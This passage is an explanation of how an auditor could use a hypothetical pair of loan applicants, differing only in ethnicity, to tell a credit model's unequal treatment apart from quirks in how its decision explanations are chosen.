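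The auditor might also compare two applicants. Popoola and Sheppard describe a hypothetical pair who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. Both get the same decision, but their explanations weight debt and income differently. If a bank gave one applicant "debt and accounts" as the reason and the other "debt and income", the auditor could not tell whether the model treated them differently or the explanation method had picked different combinations from the same list. The auditor could check which had happened by using both full lists and the points for each change.
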